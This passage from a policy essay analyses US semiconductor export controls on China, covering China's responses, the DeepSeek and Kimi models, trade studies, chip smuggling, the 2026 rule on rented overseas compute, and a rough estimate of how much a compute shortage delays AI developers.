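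By the time the memorandum appeared, SMIC had done the opposite. On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the phone marked Huawei's return to the 5G smartphone business after years in which American controls had effectively excluded it. SMIC had made the phone's main processor at 7 nanometres using deep ultraviolet lithography, printing the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error, so the method costs more per working chip than extreme ultraviolet lithography.

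The phone disproves the prediction of a retreat, but not that of a delay. TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, five years earlier, and was making 3-nanometre phone chips by the autumn of 2023. SMIC also relied on imported machines, so its success is better evidence that the tool controls came late than that China could replace foreign tools.

Sobelman and T.Z. report that China prepared for the restrictions by buying chipmaking equipment on a large scale. It had another opportunity to buy in the months before the Japanese and Dutch rules. Stockpiling machines is more useful than stockpiling chips because a factory can use a machine for many years, but the machines still need spare parts and servicing. Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC could supply some etching and deposition machines, but no Chinese company could replace ASML's advanced lithography machines.

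The government also spent more, creating the third phase of its national chip investment fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). That is close to the $52 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act set aside for the American chip industry, although the Chinese fund buys stakes in companies, while much of the American money consists of grants. Sobelman and T.Z. describe another measure, a joint purchasing platform announced in January 2023 that was supposed to give Chinese chip companies more bargaining power with suppliers.

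China at first retaliated fairly cautiously against other countries. It filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron. Sobelman and T.Z. thought China might use its strong position in older chips, which go into cars and household appliances, against countries that joined the American effort. Instead, from August 2023 China required exporters to get a licence to ship gallium and germanium, two metals used in some specialised chips and in optical equipment. China produces nearly all the world's gallium. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its new rules, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony, which has military uses.

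The mineral ban uses the same kind of leverage as the chip controls and has a similar weakness. A long ban gives buyers a reason to pay for other sources or new refineries. Refining gallium is much simpler than building a lithography machine, so China's advantage is probably easier to erode than the Dutch one.

### The decoupling debate

Decoupling is the deliberate separation of two economies' trade, investment and technology, either entirely or in chosen sectors. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, rejected general decoupling and described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. The main argument for narrow controls is that they give up few sales, are easier to enforce and give allies less reason to refuse. The United States imported about $500 billion of goods from China in 2021, according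 to Sobelman and T.Z., and China could still buy American chips for personal computers after October 2022, so in that sense the controls affected a small part of the economic relationship.

Critics such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology-policy institute, reply that the controls kept expanding. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) describes how restrictions that began with advanced chips and tools spread to other components, such as high-bandwidth memory, and from countries under an American arms embargo to other jurisdictions. The last of the Biden administration's rules, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licenses for AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

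The charge fairly describes the rules' reach, but it is less clear that their purpose grew. The 2023 and 2024 revisions mostly served the original aims by covering products and trade routes that the earlier rules had missed. Controls that left out the A800 or foreign subsidiaries would have been narrow but not very effective. The purpose was also broad from the start. Sobelman and T.Z. saw the 2022 rules as an attempt to erode China's existing capabilities as well as deny it future ones, and Sullivan had said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

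A more serious objection is that the controls helped Chinese industry become self-reliant. Sobelman and T.Z. put Nvidia's share of advanced AI chip sales in China before the controls at about 95 percent. A Chinese competitor had to persuade customers to give up a better chip and the software they already used with it. An export ban sends those customers to the competitor. In its initial assessment, CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the controls had significantly limited China's access to equipment for next-generation chips, but that China was investing more at home and American companies were losing market share, and with it revenue they needed for research. CSIS warns that this could weaken the American industry's competitiveness over time.

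Defenders of the controls answer that China wanted self-reliance long before 2022, and there is good evidence for this. The Congressional Research Service dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014, when the government set out to build a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Beijing also planned for domestic factories to meet 40 percent of China's chip demand by 2020.

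But the same history partly supports the critics. Chinese factories met only 16 percent of domestic chip demand in 2019, despite about $150 billion of public and private investment. Sobelman and T.Z. attribute the failure mainly to missing production capabilities and software. Another likely reason is that Chinese companies had little incentive to buy inferior domestic products while foreign ones were available. The government already wanted China to make its own chips, but the controls gave private buyers a reason to want this too. The controls also made the goal harder to achieve, because the factories that gained these customers could no longer buy the best machines.

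## Whether the controls slow Chinese AI: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and shares in Nvidia and other technology companies fell sharply. DeepSeek appeared to have matched the best American models with little money and inferior chips. If so, the controls had failed because having less compute had not made China fall behind in AI.

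### DeepSeek's cost and chips

Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *The Temptation of Chinese AI*, examined these claims for INSS the following month. The widely quoted cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, a general language model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and not the training of R1. The run took 57 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 2.8 million processor-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Sobelman and Genkin prefer an industry estimate of about $500 million, which includes data centres, hardware, electricity and staff. That estimate overstates the cost of V3, because DeepSeek could use the same data centres to train its next model, but the $5.6 million understates it, because it covers only the final run.

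They also found no scientific breakthrough. In their view DeepSeek had skilfully combined known techniques, and its gain was in line with an industry trend in which software alone improves performance threefold a year. Their own comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B does not really support the claim about the trend. Llama, released five months before V3, took 30.8 million processor-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, whereas five months of the trend would account for a factor of only about 1.6. But Llama is easy to beat on this measure, because it uses all its parameters for every piece of text and V3 uses only a small part of them.

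Sobelman and Genkin accepted DeepSeek's account of its hardware. The H800 was a modified version of the restricted H100, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China, like the A800, until October 2023. V3 is therefore poor evidence about the effect of the rules that BIS issued that month, and better evidence of what Chinese companies gained from the year in which they could legally buy these modified chips. Outside estimates gave DeepSeek about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and 10,000 older A100s. Some observers suspected that DeepSeek had smuggled H100s, which Sobelman and Genkin could neither confirm nor reject.

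They concluded that the controls had been "too successful", because the shortage forced Chinese companies to find methods that needed less compute. They expected the United States to stay ahead and China to stay close behind, because American companies could copy those methods and use them with more chips. They cited OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out about two weeks after R1 and outperformed it. They attributed its advantage solely to better access to processors, but gave no evidence that would separate the effect of chips from that of data, methods or staff.

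They concluded that Israel could not rely on clever engineering in place of infrastructure, because its planned national supercomputer would have the equivalent of about 1,500 H100s, fewer chips than DeepSeek used for V3 alone.

### Reversals in Washington and Beijing

American policy then changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2023 limits, and sales to China stopped. In July it reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were questioning Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

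In another dispute that autumn, BIS extended the Entity List on 29 September 2025 to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, including those in chipmaking tools. The controls resembled the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for certain goods made abroad if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. China would have reviewed applications for uses in advanced chips case by case.

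Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The opinion article *US-China* describes a one-year deal, renegotiated annually, in which China deferred its new controls and the United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 percent. Washington also suspended its ownership rule for a year. China's suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026 unless the two governments renewed it, while its rare-earth licences from April 2025 stayed in force. The episode is fairly strong evidence that US controls can backfire, since Beijing's retaliation helped persuade Washington to suspend one of them.

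In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. Case-by-case licensing took effect on 15 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters had to certify that there was enough supply in the United States and take precautions against remote use by unapproved customers.

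For months almost no chips arrived. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had American licences but deliveries were still negligible. In August, China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

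Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Washington had approved these sales, and Beijing was also keeping chips out, so American controls do not explain all of China's chip shortage in 2026.

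### Effects on trade

The most careful statistical study of the controls so far is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024 on exports of 32 semiconductor-related product groups from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore.

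Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in exports of controlled products to China with the changes over the same period in exports of those products to other countries and in exports of uncontrolled products to China. If all three would have moved in parallel without the controls, the remaining difference is the effect of the controls. Exports of controlled products to China and to other countries did follow similar trends before the controls began.

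American chip exports to China fell by 21.6 percent in the preferred estimate and by 36 percent in another, though the preferred estimate is only weakly significant. The study found no significant change in American exports of chipmaking equipment. But equipment exports to China from the other countries rose by 66 percent on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. Exports from the European Union rose by 139 percent, from Singapore by 94 percent and from Japan by 65 percent.

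Some of that increase probably had other causes. Chinese factories were already expanding under government programmes, and companies were buying early because they expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in demand across broader product groups, the estimated increase fell to about 37 percent. It was still clearly positive and grew stronger after about eight months.

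The chip figures are less informative about AI. Customs categories combine AI processors with ordinary chips that the controls never covered, so a near-total ban on the best chips can appear as a moderate fall. Nvidia chips shipped from Taiwan to China also do not count as American exports. The 26 percent fall in Taiwan's chip exports to China may be more relevant.

The study found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, which rose sharply in 2023. But the production figures do not separate advanced chips from older ones, and the trade figures end before BIS extended its control over foreign-made tools in December 2024. The study shows that China obtained plenty of machines, but it does not show how many AI chips its factories could make with them.

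### Chinese supply and Chinese complaints

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire, the former official who defended the controls before a House subcommittee, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that December that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. Both men favoured controls, and McGuire's 2027 figure is a forecast. Nvidia sells worldwide, so the ratio does not compare Chinese with American compute. Still, the gap would remain large even if Huawei made several times as many chips as expected.

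According to James, Chinese-made chips dominated the home market by August 2026. This benefits Huawei and its Chinese competitors, but a large share of a restricted market may still amount to little compute. China was also trying to replace foreign chipmaking equipment with its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, and that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

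Chinese developers have described compute as a constraint. Sobelman and Genkin report that DeepSeek's chief executive said obtaining processors would be the company's main difficulty. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on the next generation. Developers have a reason to complain if they want more chips, but admitting that they are falling behind could put off customers and investors. Lin's remark also suggests that a shortage of compute for running models can slow the training of new ones, because both use the same chips.

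### Smuggled chips and rented compute

Chinese companies have obtained some chips illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is roughly right, the number of smuggled chips was not far below Huawei's maximum output for 2025. A *New York Times* investigation, which the Israeli news site Walla summarised in November 2026, found that Chinese intelligence had for at least two years been running an operation to acquire advanced chips through smuggling and commercial companies.

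Overseas subsidiaries were another possible route. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may then have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, without the required licences. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) stated that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents still needed licences wherever they were located, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

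Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad, which BIS restricted with its rule of 19 November 2026. The rule covers data centres where customers from China, or other countries under a US arms embargo, have access to chips with a combined speed score above 12 million. An H200 scores 15,832 (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, multiplied by 8), so about 758 of them reach the limit. DeepSeek's two-month training run used 2,048 H800s, with a combined score of about 32 million. At the limit, the same run would have taken about five months.

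An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work among linked data centres, and the rule also applies if the operator changes how it uses its chips after importing them. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so it may still change the details.

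It is too early to measure the rule's effects, but Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. The Business Times (2026) reported this in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources. If the report is accurate, the earlier controls left Moonshot with a valuable source of compute, and losing it would slow the company considerably. Moonshot's successes before November 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a Chinese developer can do without American chips.

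### Open models and low prices

Chinese companies have nevertheless had real successes in AI. In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the INSS paper *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, Vaknin (2026) judges that K3 approached the performance of leading American models on some tasks. He also cites DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and ERNIE as evidence that Chinese companies can consistently produce competitive models despite the controls.

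Some people alleged that Moonshot had developed Kimi K3 partly by distilling a stronger Anthropic model, which means training Kimi K3 on that model's answers. Moonshot denied it, and sceptics of the allegation pointed out that the two models were released only about two weeks apart. The dispute matters for the controls because distillation can reduce the compute needed to develop a model. If Chinese companies relied on it heavily, they could follow American models closely but would find it harder to overtake them.

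Vaknin focuses more on who uses the models. In his account, the United States tries to keep its lead by controlling chips, tools and the best models, while China offers cheap open models, training and infrastructure, especially to developing countries. Xi announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding members, at the conference where Moonshot presented Kimi K3. China does not need the best model for this strategy to work, because switching suppliers becomes more expensive as companies and governments build applications on Chinese models and train staff to use them.

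Open weights also help with the chip shortage, although Vaknin does not make this argument. Foreign users can run a downloaded model on their own hardware, including Nvidia chips that the developer could not buy, so China can spread its models abroad without supplying all the compute. But the developer earns less from these users than from customers who pay for its own service, which leaves it less money for the next model.

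Vaknin thinks it is too early to tell whether WAICO will matter, because its budget and working methods are undecided. He advises Israel to stay out of it, work with the United States on chips and infrastructure, and assess the risks of foreign models before using them in government or defence.

### How long a shortage might delay a developer

A simple calculation shows how a large shortage of compute could produce a fairly short delay. Suppose a developer has one-fifth of the leader's compute, and that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, rises sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated roughly that rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The smaller developer reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when

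*(1/5) × 6^t = 1*, so *t = ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 0.9 years*

or about 11 months. This is an illustration, not a measurement of China's position, and it is not Ella's argument. It assumes that capability depends only on compute and efficiency, that every improvement is immediately open to all and works equally well with less compute, and that the smaller developer's compute does not grow.

The estimated delay depends considerably on the assumptions. It is about 18 months at the threefold annual improvement in efficiency that Sobelman and Genkin use, but about eight months if each year efficiency rises sixfold and the smaller developer doubles its compute. These figures measure the time needed to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have advanced by then. Better algorithms that everyone shares also do not remove the disadvantage in running models, because the smaller developer can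 still serve only about a fifth as many users with an equally demanding model.

If the leader keeps a new method secret for six months, the smaller developer may get it up to six months later. Sobelman and Genkin suggested that Washington could restrict the publication of basic AI research, as it did with nuclear research during the Manhattan Project. That would probably lengthen the delay, but it would also slow American researchers who learn from published work. It would not stop Chinese companies from finding their own methods, as DeepSeek did.

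In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had generally estimated. This supports the idea that a developer with fewer chips can make substantial progress with better methods. Even so, the 758 H200s that reach the new remote-access limit would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed.

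Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms as well as to train the finished model, so a developer with a fifth of the leader's chips can try fewer ideas. The calculation leaves this out because it is based on efficiency improving at the same rate for every developer, regardless of how many chips each has. If the best methods stay secret, a shortage of chips could also slow the algorithmic progress that is supposed to make up for it.
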